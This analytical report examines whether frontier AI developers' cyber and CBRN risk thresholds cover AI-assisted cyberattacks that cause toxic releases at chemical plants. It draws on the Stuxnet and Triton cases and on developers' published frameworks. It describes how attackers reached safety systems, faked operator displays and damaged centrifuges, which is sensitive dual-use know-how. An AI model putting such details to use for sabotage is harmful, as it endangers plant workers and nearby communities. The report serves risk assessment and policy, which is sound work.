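# Cyberattacks with physical or chemical consequences and the risk domains of frontier AI

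## Industrial control systems and the risk domains of AI developers

Cyber-physical harm is injury, death, damage or a release of dangerous material caused by tampering with the computers that run machinery. Power stations, water works, railways and chemical plants depend on these computers. The companies that build the most capable AI models have rules for severe risks, which they sort into categories. Two of the usual categories are relevant to a chemical plant: cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A cyberattack that releases toxic gas can kill in much the same way as a chemical weapon, so it is not obvious which category covers it, if either does.

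In a hypothetical case, a person with the help of an AI model enters a chemical plant's network, defeats the plant's protection and causes a toxic release. The release kills 80 people, seriously injures 300 and does $600 million of damage. The attacker never makes, buys or carries the chemical, because the plant already holds it for ordinary industrial use.

### How a plant is controlled

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and run physical processes, as opposed to the information technology (IT) of an office. The UK government's research summary, *Cyber security vulnerabilities of operational technologies* (2025), describes its use in manufacturing, power generation and water treatment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) also applies the term to building ventilation and electronic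 door locks.

The basic unit of an industrial control system is the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the pressure in a vessel, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, calculates a correction and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, breaker, switch or motor, which acts on the process. The sensor then measures the result and the loop repeats. According to NIST, each cycle can take from milliseconds to minutes. A large plant has many such loops, and the output of one may determine the set point of another.

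The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors and other equipment. Engineers write its instructions on a separate workstation and load them into its memory, so they can easily update them when production changes. For the same reason, an intruder who reaches the programming interface may be able to change what the machinery does.

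Operators monitor the plant and adjust set points through a display. Much of what they know about conditions inside the pipes comes from that display, so an attacker has a reason to falsify it. NIST's list of incidents includes inaccurate information on operators' displays, which can hide an unauthorised change or lead operators to take harmful actions.

Plants with dangerous processes add a safety instrumented system (SIS), a separate control system with its own sensors, logic and actuators. It shuts a process down when a reading passes a safety limit that engineers set in advance. Designers traditionally kept the SIS physically and logically separate from the ordinary controls, with no network link, so that a fault in the controls could not disable the shutdown. Some newer products let the two communicate or combine them into one system, and NIST warns that a combined design could give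 a sophisticated attacker access to both.

Other protective devices contain no computer. A relief valve opens and a rupture disc bursts when the pressure gets too high, whatever the software commands. A mechanical gauge still gives a true reading when the digital display is wrong, and an operator can close some valves by hand. NIST tells plant owners to take these devices into account when they estimate what a digital incident could do, but cautions that manual measures need people and time, and that somebody may have to travel to a remote site first.

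### How office and plant networks connect

Operational technology (OT) once ran its own protocols on special hardware and had little contact with anything outside the plant. Plants then adopted ordinary computers, operating systems and network protocols because owners wanted production figures at head office, remote maintenance and cheaper standard equipment. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that both opportunists and highly capable attackers target exposed OT connections. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), which published the same guidance, describes OT environments as more interconnected than ever.

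NIST recommends separating the office and plant networks with a firewalled buffer zone, so that no traffic passes directly from the office to the plant, and using separate accounts and passwords on each side. A stricter option is a one-way gateway, which lets data leave the plant network but not enter it. Some owners do neither and leave equipment open to the internet. CADE's *UK NCSC warns of growing risk from internet-exposed operational technology* describes an advisory of 27 August 2026 that followed a wave of attacks on US water utilities in July. The attackers reached internet-facing PLCs and in some cases disrupted operations, though the NCSC called the real-world disruption it had seen limited.

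Security practices from office IT work poorly in an industrial plant. An office computer lasts three to five years, and its users can usually tolerate a restart. Operational technology (OT) often stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer, sometimes on an operating system that its maker no longer supports, and engineers may have to plan an outage weeks ahead to install a security update. Office staff chiefly protect data, whereas plant staff must put human safety first. NIST lists the release of hazardous material and deaths in the surrounding community among the possible consequences of an OT incident. Attackers have already written malware for industrial equipment. A timeline by the industrial security company Dragos, in a study for Britain's nuclear regulator, includes Stuxnet in 2010 and Triton, also called Trisis, in 2017.

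For an attacker with network access to cause a toxic release, they must push the process into a dangerous state, the SIS must fail to stop it, and the mechanical devices must be inadequate for what follows. Judging whether this can happen at a given site requires process knowledge, the engineering understanding of how a particular plant behaves and what would make it fail dangerously. Even defenders find this hard, and NIST observes that OT specialists often need to consult experts in the physical process before they can say what effects an incident would have.

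Attackers seem to divide the work in a similar way. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, a trade-press account of findings by Dragos, describes groups that specialise in gaining entry and then hand the compromised network to others with deep knowledge of industrial control. An AI model could help with either part, so a test of its hacking ability does not necessarily show whether it could help cause a release.

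### Frontier frameworks and risk domains

A frontier framework is a developer's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies had frameworks by June 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its account is therefore a good guide to what developers think they are doing, but less reliable on whether their measures are enough.

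Developers' frameworks cover a small part of the risks from AI. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they suit risks where the model adds danger beyond existing tools, the harm is severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it is sudden or irreversible. A toxic release is sudden, and the deaths it causes are irreversible. Its scale is more debatable, because the Forum's benchmark for economic damage is tens of billions of dollars and the hypothetical release causes $600 million in damage.

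A risk domain is a category of harm, such as cyber or CBRN, with its own threat models, tests and thresholds. Analysts build the threat model first, either by starting from a catastrophe and working back to what an AI model might contribute, or by starting from the model's abilities and working forward to how someone might misuse them. They consult specialists, hold workshops and run tabletop exercises. The resulting scenarios specify a kind of attacker, the tasks that attacker must carry out and the model abilities that would help. Later steps, such as designing tests, depend on these scenarios, so if none describes a chemical release from an industrial plant, developers are unlikely to test whether a model could help cause one.

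In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum saw consensus forming around three domains: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour, which includes models that act against human intentions. Its summary of the CBRN domain centres on weapons of mass destruction and on help with specialist knowledge, novel agents or production methods. Its summary of the cyber domain includes attacks on critical infrastructure, but describes the harm as widespread disruption of essential services, with economic and social consequences. Neither summary mentions the release of chemicals already held at a factory. Both summaries cover several companies, however, and each company words its own thresholds differently.

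Plant safety has a similar division. NIST notes that safety assessments look mainly at the physical world and information security assessments at the digital one, but that the two overlap in OT. It therefore says that people who assess security must be able to recognise risks with safety implications, and that people who assess safety must know what physical effects an attack could have.

Developers usually judge misuse risk by uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. In biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the concern as lower barriers to creating known or even novel threats. The measured uplift depends on the baseline. The Forum reported in 2025 that Microsoft's framework compared a model with currently available tools and information, including models whose weights anyone can download. With that baseline,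 a new model's uplift is small if a rival has already released something equally dangerous, even though the attacker is just as well equipped. Many small increments can also add up to a large one, which the Forum calls "risk creep". A baseline fixed at some past year avoids this, but it holds a cautious developer to a standard that its competitors may ignore.

AI could help an attacker at any stage, from the first intrusion to understanding the industrial process. A skilled intruder who knows nothing about chemical engineering might gain most from help with the engineering, while a disgruntled process engineer might gain most from help with hacking.

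### Capability thresholds, outcome thresholds and safety cases

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. An outcome threshold is based on a harmful result the model could help bring about. The developer names the intolerable result, writes scenarios that lead to it and tests whether the model could uniquely enable one of them. Meta took this approach in its February 2025 framework.

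Capability thresholds were the commoner kind at that time, and the Frontier Model Forum explains why: developers can measure an ability more easily than they can estimate a risk. It also concedes that capability thresholds alone may miss how people would use a system after its release. (The Forum's later report uses "outcome-focused thresholds" in a different sense, for the criteria by which a developer decides whether a model that has crossed a capability threshold is safe enough to release with its safeguards in place.)

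The choice of threshold affects whether the attack on the plant is covered. A capability threshold for finding and exploiting software flaws could cover a model that would help the attacker, even if the people who wrote the threshold never considered chemicals. It would miss a model that was weaker at hacking but helped mainly by supplying process knowledge. An outcome threshold for mass casualties from industrial sabotage would explicitly cover the chemical release, but the developer would need a way to test for that outcome, and nobody can stage it at a working plant.

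On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. This level concerns finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Reaching this threshold triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had reported in August that the company was revising the framework behind the designation.

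A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable for a stated use. A threshold determines when a developer must act, and the developer must then use a safety case to show that the action was enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes, along with safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and before outside release.

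Hazardous plants also depend on safety arguments, and a cyberattack can invalidate them. StJohn-Green (2019) drew that lesson in *If it is not secure, it is not safe* from the first reported attack on a safety instrumented system (SIS). The argument that a plant is safe because its SIS will shut it down holds only if nobody has tampered with the SIS.

### What makes a domain responsible for a harm

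A heading in a framework does not settle responsibility. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes a process in which developers specify thresholds, evaluations and mitigations before they build a model. Put threat modelling in front of these and there are four tests. A domain is responsible for a harm when it passes all of them:

1. Threat model: the developer has a scenario that names the harm. For the hypothetical case this means deaths from a toxic release, since a general reference to infrastructure could mean no more than a power cut.
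2. Evaluation: the developer measures the ability that the harm requires, which here includes defeating a plant's protection as well as entering its network.
3. Threshold: a model with that ability would trip a trigger in the domain.
4. Safeguard: when the trigger trips, the developer does something that would hinder the attacker, such as restricting access, monitoring use or holding the model back.

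A domain can pass only some of these. A developer might include attacks on industrial plants in its threat model but test its models only on office networks, leaving the risk to plants unmeasured. Or a model might cross a general hacking threshold, triggering safeguards that also happen to protect plants. But an attacker who already had network access and wanted only engineering advice might never encounter those safeguards.

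The claim under examination is that harm of the kind in the hypothetical case falls between the domains. It has two halves:

- Cyber thresholds count only digital damage, such as stolen data, disabled computers and interrupted services.
- CBRN thresholds count only help with weapons, such as help to make or acquire a chemical agent.

A toxic release caused by a cyberattack falls into a gap between a developer's risk domains only if neither its cyber threshold nor its CBRN threshold covers it. If the cyber threshold includes deaths at a plant, the cyber domain covers the release on paper, though the developer may not test for it. If the CBRN threshold includes any deliberate release of toxic material, it covers an intruder who releases chemicals stored at a plant as well as a chemist who makes his own. Even if neither threshold covers the release, AI developers are not necessarily the ones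 who should close the gap, because the plant's owner and its regulators have duties of their own.

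## How Stuxnet and Triton reached physical equipment

Stuxnet was malware written to damage uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, where it operated between about 2007 and 2010. Triton was malware that reached the safety instrumented system (SIS) of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017. Security companies analyzed both and published much of what they found. Readers can use their reports to follow each attack from an ordinary computer towards the machinery and to see how much of the work was hacking.

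*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) divides a cyberattack on physical equipment into three layers. The malware spreads through the IT layer, manipulates the industrial controllers in the second layer, and causes damage in the physical layer, where the valves and motors are. Each layer calls for different work: network intrusion to reach a computer that can program the controllers, controller engineering to make them do what the attacker wants, and process knowledge to identify which action would break something.

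### How Stuxnet got in and recognised its target

Natanz enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges at about 63,000 revolutions per minute. At the time of the attack, Iran piped the centrifuges together in groups of 164, called cascades. Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1, was an old design that broke often. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) who put the failure rate at up to ten percent a year. To cope with this, Iran added a protection system that closed valves around any centrifuge that began to vibrate, so that the others could keep running.

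The earliest known version of Stuxnet could not spread by itself. According to Langner, somebody had to install it on an engineer's computer or pass on a USB stick with an infected configuration file, which took effect when the engineer opened it in the controller maker's software. A later version copied itself across local networks and onto USB sticks. The February 2011 edition of Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* lists four flaws in Microsoft software that this version exploited before Microsoft had patched them. The attackers had also obtained two companies' digital certificates, which let parts of the malware pass as legitimate drivers.

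The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so the malware had to reach them on a removable drive or a portable computer. Symantec used the infection history inside its samples to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organisations that all had a presence in Iran. The samples do not show who carried the malware into Natanz. Langner believes it was contractors, who had permission to enter the plant but much weaker security than the plant had. Symantec also mentions a contractor, or an insider, but labels its reconstruction speculation.

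By late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, about 60 percent of them in Iran. To affect machinery, the malware first had to find a computer with the Siemens software that engineers use to program controllers, and then a particular model of controller. For the attack on rotor speed, that controller also had to be connected to at least 33 frequency converters (power supplies that set the speed of a motor) from either of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. The malware then monitored the motors for about 13 days to check that they were running in the expected range before it interfered with them.

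These conditions show how much the attackers knew, or thought they knew, about the site. Albright and his colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used either make of converter, and officials told them that the IAEA did not know. If Natanz was the target, the attackers had information about its equipment that international inspectors lacked.

### The attack on gas pressure

Stuxnet had two payloads, the parts of the malware that do the damage. The older and more complicated one used the system that protected Iran's centrifuges to raise the gas pressure inside them.

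A centrifuge has to run at near-vacuum pressure. When the protection system shut off several centrifuges in the same part of a cascade, pressure rose in the remaining ones, so Iran had fitted exhaust valves to release the excess. Stuxnet closed valves at both ends of the cascade, which let gas flow in but not out, and kept the exhaust valves shut. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that it kept them shut by falsifying the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that the devices operating the valves registered any pressure as normal.

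If the attack had kept running, it would have turned the gas solid and wrecked hundreds of centrifuges for each infected controller. Instead, the code monitored the centrifuges closely and stopped the attack before that happened. Langner infers from this that the attackers wanted to put extra stress on the rotors so that they would fail early and the failures would look like the result of poor manufacture. After a sudden mass failure, Iranian engineers would have realized that something else was wrong.

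Symantec's 2011 dossier describes this payload as unfinished and inactive, which was true of the samples Symantec had then. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) reports Symantec's later finding, based on an older sample, that an earlier version secretly closed valves in six of the 18 cascades in a module, and that this strategy was apparently active by late 2007.

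### The attack on rotor speed

In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler method. The new payload commanded the motors to speed up to 84,600 revolutions per minute, about a third above normal, in a 15-minute attack. Roughly 27 days later, in a 50-minute attack, it commanded them to slow almost to a stop and then return to normal speed. The two attacks then alternated. Both could break rotors, because a centrifuge vibrates dangerously as it passes through critical speeds while speeding up or slowing down.

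Albright and his colleagues found the strongest link to Natanz in the motor frequencies in Stuxnet's code. After the slowdown, the code returned the motors to 1,064 cycles per second. In 2008, before anyone outside the operation knew of Stuxnet, a government official had given them the same figure as the IR-1's nominal frequency. At the code's top frequency, 1,410 cycles per second, the rotor wall would move at about 443 metres per second, and the rotor's aluminium tube can withstand about 440 to 450.

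The commands are documented, but their mechanical effects are estimates, and the centrifuges may never have reached either extreme. At the rate of acceleration in the code, they would have reached between 1,324 and 1,381 cycles per second after 15 minutes, depending on their starting speed. That could still break a rotor, since it may be above another critical speed. The slowdown may have been so gradual that the motors lost less than a fifth of their speed before the attack ended.

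### What the operators saw

During the pressure attack, Stuxnet replayed a stored 21-second loop of normal sensor readings, which misled the control room operators and any alarm that relied on the same data. The Langner Group's *Matching Langner's Stuxnet analysis and Symantec's dossier update* (2011) notes that Symantec had independently confirmed the use of pre-recorded input, which Langner had published in November 2010.

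Symantec and Langner disagree about how the speed attack was hidden from operators. Symantec describes a similar replay, in which the malware recorded earlier frequencies and played them back to the monitoring software. Langner says the malware used replay only in the pressure attack. In his account, the speed attack suspended the controller's normal program, so the values in its memory stopped updating and the display kept showing the last normal speed. In both accounts the display would have looked normal, but Langner notes that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the rotors change speed if they had taken off their ear protection.

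A false display did not necessarily disable every protection. Symantec warned that the speed attack also blocked a part of the controller's program that may have handled emergency shutdowns. But it told Albright and his colleagues that it had found no code to stop the plant from emptying the gas from its centrifuges. Langner adds that the attackers did not interfere with the separate protection system during the speed attack, though they already had code that could have disabled it.

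### How many centrifuges Stuxnet destroyed

The usual estimate that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 centrifuges comes from inspection records that were not designed to measure sabotage. In November 2009 the IAEA reported 8,692 installed centrifuges at Natanz. Its next report, in February 2010, showed that Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one module. Those 11 cascades had held 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and his colleagues concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, probably because they had broken.

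They were not certain that Stuxnet was the cause. The module had been in trouble since August 2009, and a batch of badly made centrifuges could have failed together, though it would be odd for the second module to be worse than the first and then take so long to fail. The date also fitted an Iranian official's statement that malware had reached the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months" before November 2010, and Iran's president admitted that software had created problems for "a limited number" of centrifuges.

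The claim became firmer over time. By February 2011, the Institute for Science and International Security was writing that Stuxnet was believed to have destroyed about 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). That October, the Institute's paper on the IR-1's performance stated the destruction as fact (Institute for Science and International Security, 2011). Langner still called the outcome unclear in 2013, because nobody outside Iran knew how many controllers the malware had infected, and the problems visible in the 2009 inspection reports could in theory have had another cause. Stuxnet probably destroyed centrifuges, and 1,000 is the best public estimate of how many, though it is not a count.

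The setback to Iran was modest by any account. Iran Times quotes the Institute's judgement that the attack delayed the centrifuge programme at Natanz in 2010 but did not delay the build-up of low-enriched uranium. The Institute took the limited damage as a sign that destroying centrifuges through a cyberattack may be harder than people assume. Langner thinks the attackers could have done much more damage but held back. The code for the pressure attack supports him, since the malware monitored the centrifuges and stopped before they all failed. But the plant's other defences might have thwarted a more violent version.

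### Triton's route to the safety system

In mid-November 2017 Dragos found malware written for the Triconex, a safety controller sold by Schneider Electric. Mandiant, the incident-response arm of the security company FireEye, had been called to the affected site, and it named the malware Triton in December. Dragos called it Trisis, and the US government called it HatMan (ICS-CERT, *HatMan*, 2019). None of the early technical reports named the victim, but Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON* identifies it as a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

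The public account of the route has a gap at the start. According to Tripwire's *New Triton Attack Framework Targeting ICS Systems*, which summarises FireEye's findings, the intruder gained access to the distributed control system that operators use to run the plant, then moved on to the SIS. CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017) quotes FireEye as saying that the intruder next gained remote access to the workstation that engineers use to program the safety controllers.

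How the intruder got from the office network to the control system is less clear. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) describes a common weakness that lets someone who has stolen an engineer's password connect remotely to a network that the SIS shares with the ordinary controls. Dragos offers this as a general explanation and does not claim to have found that the Saudi intruder used this route.

The key switch on the Triconex controller should have stopped the final step. When the switch is in the "run" position, the controller does not accept arbitrary changes to its program, but at the Saudi plant it was in the "program" position while the plant was operating. Better isolation of the SIS would also have helped. Dragos describes plants that put a firewall around the SIS so that other computers can read its data but not alter its settings.

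CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team for the European Union's institutions, relays a FireEye report that the same group later spent almost a year inside a second facility's networks before reaching its SIS workstation. That delay is consistent with CERT-EU's comment that attackers have to learn a target's industrial process and build tools for it.

### Why the Saudi plant shut down safely

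Triton could read and write programs on the safety controllers and query their state, according to a FireEye finding quoted in TechTarget's *Triton framework used in industrial control attacks*. An attacker with that access could in principle make the SIS stop a healthy plant or keep it from stopping a dangerous one. The second is more serious because an accident, or another attack on the ordinary controls, could then go further than the designers meant to allow.

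In the Triton attack, some of the controllers entered what FireEye calls a failed safe state and automatically shut the process down. The owner then investigated and found the malware. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense attributes the shutdown to a problem in the malware.

The equipment's design made a shutdown the likely result of such an error. A Triconex controller runs the same logic on three processors, which vote on the output, and it takes a processor out of service if that processor disagrees with the other two. Safety controllers also generally have output cards that can put equipment into a known safe condition if the main processors fail. Engineers built these features to handle faulty electronics, and they can't be relied on to stop a more careful intruder. In this case, they turned the attacker's mistake into a shutdown that interrupted production and revealed the intrusion.

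### What the Triton attackers intended

The intrusion, the malware's functions and the shutdown are well established, but the attackers' purpose is an inference. They already had access to the control system and could have used it to stop the plant, so they seem to have wanted something more from the SIS. Wylie led Dragos's analysis of the malware and uses it to make a similar argument in *TRISIS Takeaways*. He notes that there were simpler ways to cause a shutdown, and regards Triton as a tool for keeping access to the safety controllers, probably for use alongside an attack on the control network.

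FireEye reached the same view with "moderate confidence". Israel Defense's *New Malware Caused Operational Disruption to Critical Infrastructure in Mideast* quotes its assessment that the attacker was developing the ability to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down inadvertently. ITPro's *TRITON malware threatens industrial machinery with physical damage* reports that FireEye was equally confident that a state had sponsored the attack, partly because there was no sign of a financial motive. An attacker still developing an ability may not have decided when, or whether, to use it. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* raises the possibility that the attackers were still exploring how the system worked.

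Dragos' analysis lacks the evidence that would help most, the replacement safety logic. Triton was a means of delivering that logic, which was in separate files that Dragos did not receive. Without them, Dragos could not tell which limits the attacker meant to change, and it wrote that the safety implications were "not currently known".

In March 2022 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. Prosecutors allege that he and others designed Triton to disable the safety systems at the site, which they describe as a refinery, while everything appeared normal. They say this would have let the attackers damage the refinery and injure people nearby, but that a fault caused two emergency shutdowns instead. Sabotage at a refinery could injure people nearby through an explosion or a release of toxic gas. The allegations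 concern what the attackers would have been able to do, and do not establish that anyone had chosen a toxic release as the goal or worked out how to cause one.

### Dividing the work

The two attacks needed the same three kinds of work in very different proportions.

| Kind of work | Stuxnet | Triton |
|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | Infected USB sticks and engineers' computers; later, self-copying code with four unpatched Microsoft flaws | Remote access to the control system and to the workstation that programs the SIS |
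| Controller engineering | Code for two models of Siemens controller that operated valves or motors while displays stayed normal | Code that could read and rewrite the programs of Triconex safety controllers |
| Process knowledge | Pressures and speeds likely to shorten a rotor's life without an obvious mass failure | Unknown, because Dragos did not have the replacement safety logic |

The unpatched flaws that Stuxnet is known for helped it move between Windows computers, and their fame may lead readers to overrate the first row. Langner found that at the controller level, Stuxnet exploited no programming errors. It relied on legitimate features of the product, which the manufacturer could not remove with a quick update. Writing the code that attacked the controllers required an understanding of Siemens controllers, which a specialist in breaking into Windows would not necessarily have had.

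Stuxnet's developers also had to understand centrifuges. Symantec estimated that the work may have taken five to ten core developers six months, with many others in support, and required a replica of the control hardware for testing. Langner argues that the attackers must also have tested on a working cascade with real uranium hexafluoride, since an empty centrifuge behaves quite differently. He did not see such a test site, but infers that one existed because such a complex attack would have had little hope of working untested.

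Triton's developers had clearly done the controller engineering, apart from the error that exposed them. It is unclear whether they knew the process well enough to hurt anyone. According to Dragos, they would have had to find a point in the process that only the SIS protected. Dragos considers this knowledge hard to acquire and probably impossible to get through network spying alone, so it judged deliberate destruction less likely than a shutdown.

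Spies can still steal some of the necessary information. *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a different Russian campaign that ran from 2011 to 2018. Its operators broke into energy companies and took data about their industrial control systems. An attacker can learn from such data what equipment a site has and how its owner configured it, but may learn much less about what would happen inside a reactor vessel after a given valve closed.

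Langner is more pessimistic about how long the need for process knowledge will protect plants. He thinks that more than half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, which an attacker who wanted publicity would not need to do. Power stations and chemical plants also use standard products from a few vendors, so an engineer who knows the controls of one plant can apply much of that knowledge at another. Dragos disagrees about the SIS, arguing that each installation is unique even when the equipment is the same, because engineers design it around the hazards of that process.

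Langner and Dragos can both be right because they describe different kinds of knowledge. An attacker who knows a control product can use much of that knowledge at other sites, but which failure would be dangerous depends largely on the site. Langner's example is a simultaneous attack on many power stations or substations, none of which has to fail in a particularly dangerous way. An attacker who wanted a toxic release from one chemical plant would have to understand that plant's process, so Dragos has the better argument in that case.

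Neither attack completed all the steps that the hypothetical chemical release requires. Stuxnet probably caused physical damage, and its first version took over a protection system to do so, but that system protected centrifuges rather than the public. Triton reached a system that protects people but then failed. To cause the release, an attacker would need both Triton's kind of access and something like the process knowledge behind Stuxnet.

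### What cyber and CBRN reviewers would have recorded

Suppose an AI developer had asked a cyber reviewer and a CBRN reviewer to assess each attack, and each reviewer had looked only for the harms usual in their own domain.

The cyber reviewer could have written at length about the unpatched flaws Stuxnet exploited, the certificates it misused and the roughly 100,000 computers it infected. Almost all of this concerns how the malware got in. A reviewer who measured severity by the number of infected computers would give great weight to machines where the malware did no physical harm, and might leave out the 1,000 broken centrifuges. The controller code could also score poorly on a scale that rewards finding new software flaws, because it did not need any.

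Stuxnet damaged a nuclear programme by attacking a plant that handled radioactive gas, but it helped nobody build a bomb, so the CBRN reviewer would have found no uplift by the usual measure. This reviewer would still probably have been better placed than the cyber reviewer to judge the process knowledge involved. The behaviour of centrifuges under pressure is itself a proliferation concern, and a developer that restricts such information to prevent enrichment might also hinder a saboteur who asked for it. That protection would be accidental and would not extend to the ordinary engineering of a petrochemical plant.

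For Triton, the cyber reviewer could have recorded a serious intrusion and an interruption to production. If the form had no place for the loss of a safety function, the entry would look much like one for any other attack that temporarily stopped a factory. The CBRN reviewer would have left the form blank, since nobody made, acquired or released a chemical agent. Both forms would be accurate, but neither would show that an intruder had been able to rewrite the system meant to prevent a lethal accident.

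## The view that the cyber domain already covers physical harm

The hypothetical attacker causes the toxic release by entering a network and tampering with computers, so it is natural to see the release as a cyberattack with unusually severe consequences. On this view, the cyber domain already covers the case. Several developers mention industrial systems or critical infrastructure in their cyber rules, and their safeguards against hacking would obstruct the attacker whatever he planned to do with the valves.

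### Physical harm in the developers' own words

The clearest support for this view is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main set of rules for severe risks. It has two levels for cybersecurity. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. For each level, OpenAI describes the ability that triggers it and the severe harm it fears. At Critical, that harm is a catastrophe caused by people acting alone and hacking OpenAI's own infrastructure or "military or industrial systems", which plainly include a chemical plant's controls.

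OpenAI has also connected industrial systems with the High level. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose ‘High’ Cybersecurity Risk* (2025), the company warned in December 2025 that its models might develop working zero-day exploits, which attack flaws unknown to the software's maker, or might assist "industrial intrusion operations aimed at real-world effects". That phrase is broad, but it probably doesn't refer only to data theft.

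OpenAI wrote its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, and uses it alongside the older document. The newer framework defines the cyber risk as large-scale, sophisticated attacks, "including on critical systems". The top two of its three cyber tiers reuse most of the older document's wording for High and Critical.

Microsoft goes further by naming a type of target in the threshold itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) sets out the cyber thresholds of six member companies as they stood in January 2026. A model reaches Microsoft's High level when it gives someone of low to medium skill meaningful help with "highly disruptive or destructive cyber-attacks, including on critical infrastructure". A large chemical plant would normally count as critical infrastructure, so an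 assessor at Microsoft could apply the threshold as written to the hypothetical case.

Google uses more general language. In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), the cyber domain covers models that help someone develop, prepare or execute a cyberattack. A model crosses the threshold if it helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Google does not limit the kind of harm, so deaths at an industrial plant could count as well as financial losses, but an assessor could also apply the threshold faithfully without considering such deaths.

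The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives this view some support. It advises developers to begin threat modelling with the worst outcomes, and its first example is a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. A developer that follows this advice should have such an attack in mind before designing any tests.

These passages show that some cyber thresholds count more than digital damage. This refutes one half of the claim that the harm falls between domains, at least as a general statement. The companies differ a good deal, however, and most describe the harm more broadly than the ability they look for. The table uses OpenAI's and Google's own frameworks and, for the other companies, the Forum's January wording.

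| Developer and level | Harm named | Ability that trips the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | None | Material help for a moderately skilled person in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Destructive cyberattacks | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated attacks, for example with zero-day exploits, complex malware or extensive hidden intrusions |
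| Google | Harm at severe scale, of no particular kind | Sufficient help with high-impact cyberattacks |
| Meta | Compromise of a corporate network; exploitation of popular software; widespread economic damage from fraud | Automated compromise of a well-protected network; automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days before defenders can patch them; fraud at scale |
| Microsoft, High | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Meaningful help for a person of low to medium skill, for example by finding zero-days or developing complex malware |
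| Microsoft, Critical | None | Meaningful help for a low-skilled person in finding and exploiting major flaws, or enabling experts to carry out novel attacks on hardened targets |
| OpenAI, High | A larger volume of existing kinds of attack, which upsets the balance between attackers and defenders | Removing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets |
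| OpenAI, Critical | Catastrophe from hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's infrastructure | Finding and exploiting zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |

Meta is the clearest exception to the view. It is the only company in the table that uses outcome thresholds, but none of its three cyber outcomes involves machinery or injury. An attack on a plant could still meet the first outcome if the intruder compromised the company's office network on the way. Meta would then be counting the break-in, whether or not anyone died at the plant.

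Anthropic's "destructive" is ambiguous, because it could also describe an attack that only wipes a company's computers. Amazon's threshold does not mention consequences. The Forum's table covers only its members, so it omits xAI. Any company may have revised its wording since January.

### What a model must be able to do

The harms a developer names explain why it worries about a model, but they do not necessarily affect whether the model crosses the threshold. Neither of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical requires the model to understand what the target controls. The "critical systems" in the first condition could include a plant's controllers, but a model could also meet that condition by exploiting widely used office software.

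A model that was better than any human at finding flaws in browsers and operating systems but knew no chemical engineering would reach OpenAI's Critical level, whose stated rationale mentions industrial systems. A model that was mediocre at finding flaws would not reach that level, even if it could work out from a plant's drawings which failure only the safety instrumented system (SIS) protects against. Yet this second model could supply the knowledge that Dragos thought the Triton attackers would find hard to acquire.

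This objection applies less to Microsoft's High level, because the attack on infrastructure is part of the threshold. But Microsoft's two examples of how a model might help are finding zero-day exploits and developing complex malware. It adds "other tactics, techniques, and procedures", which might include engineering advice, but an assessor working from the examples would probably test for hacking.

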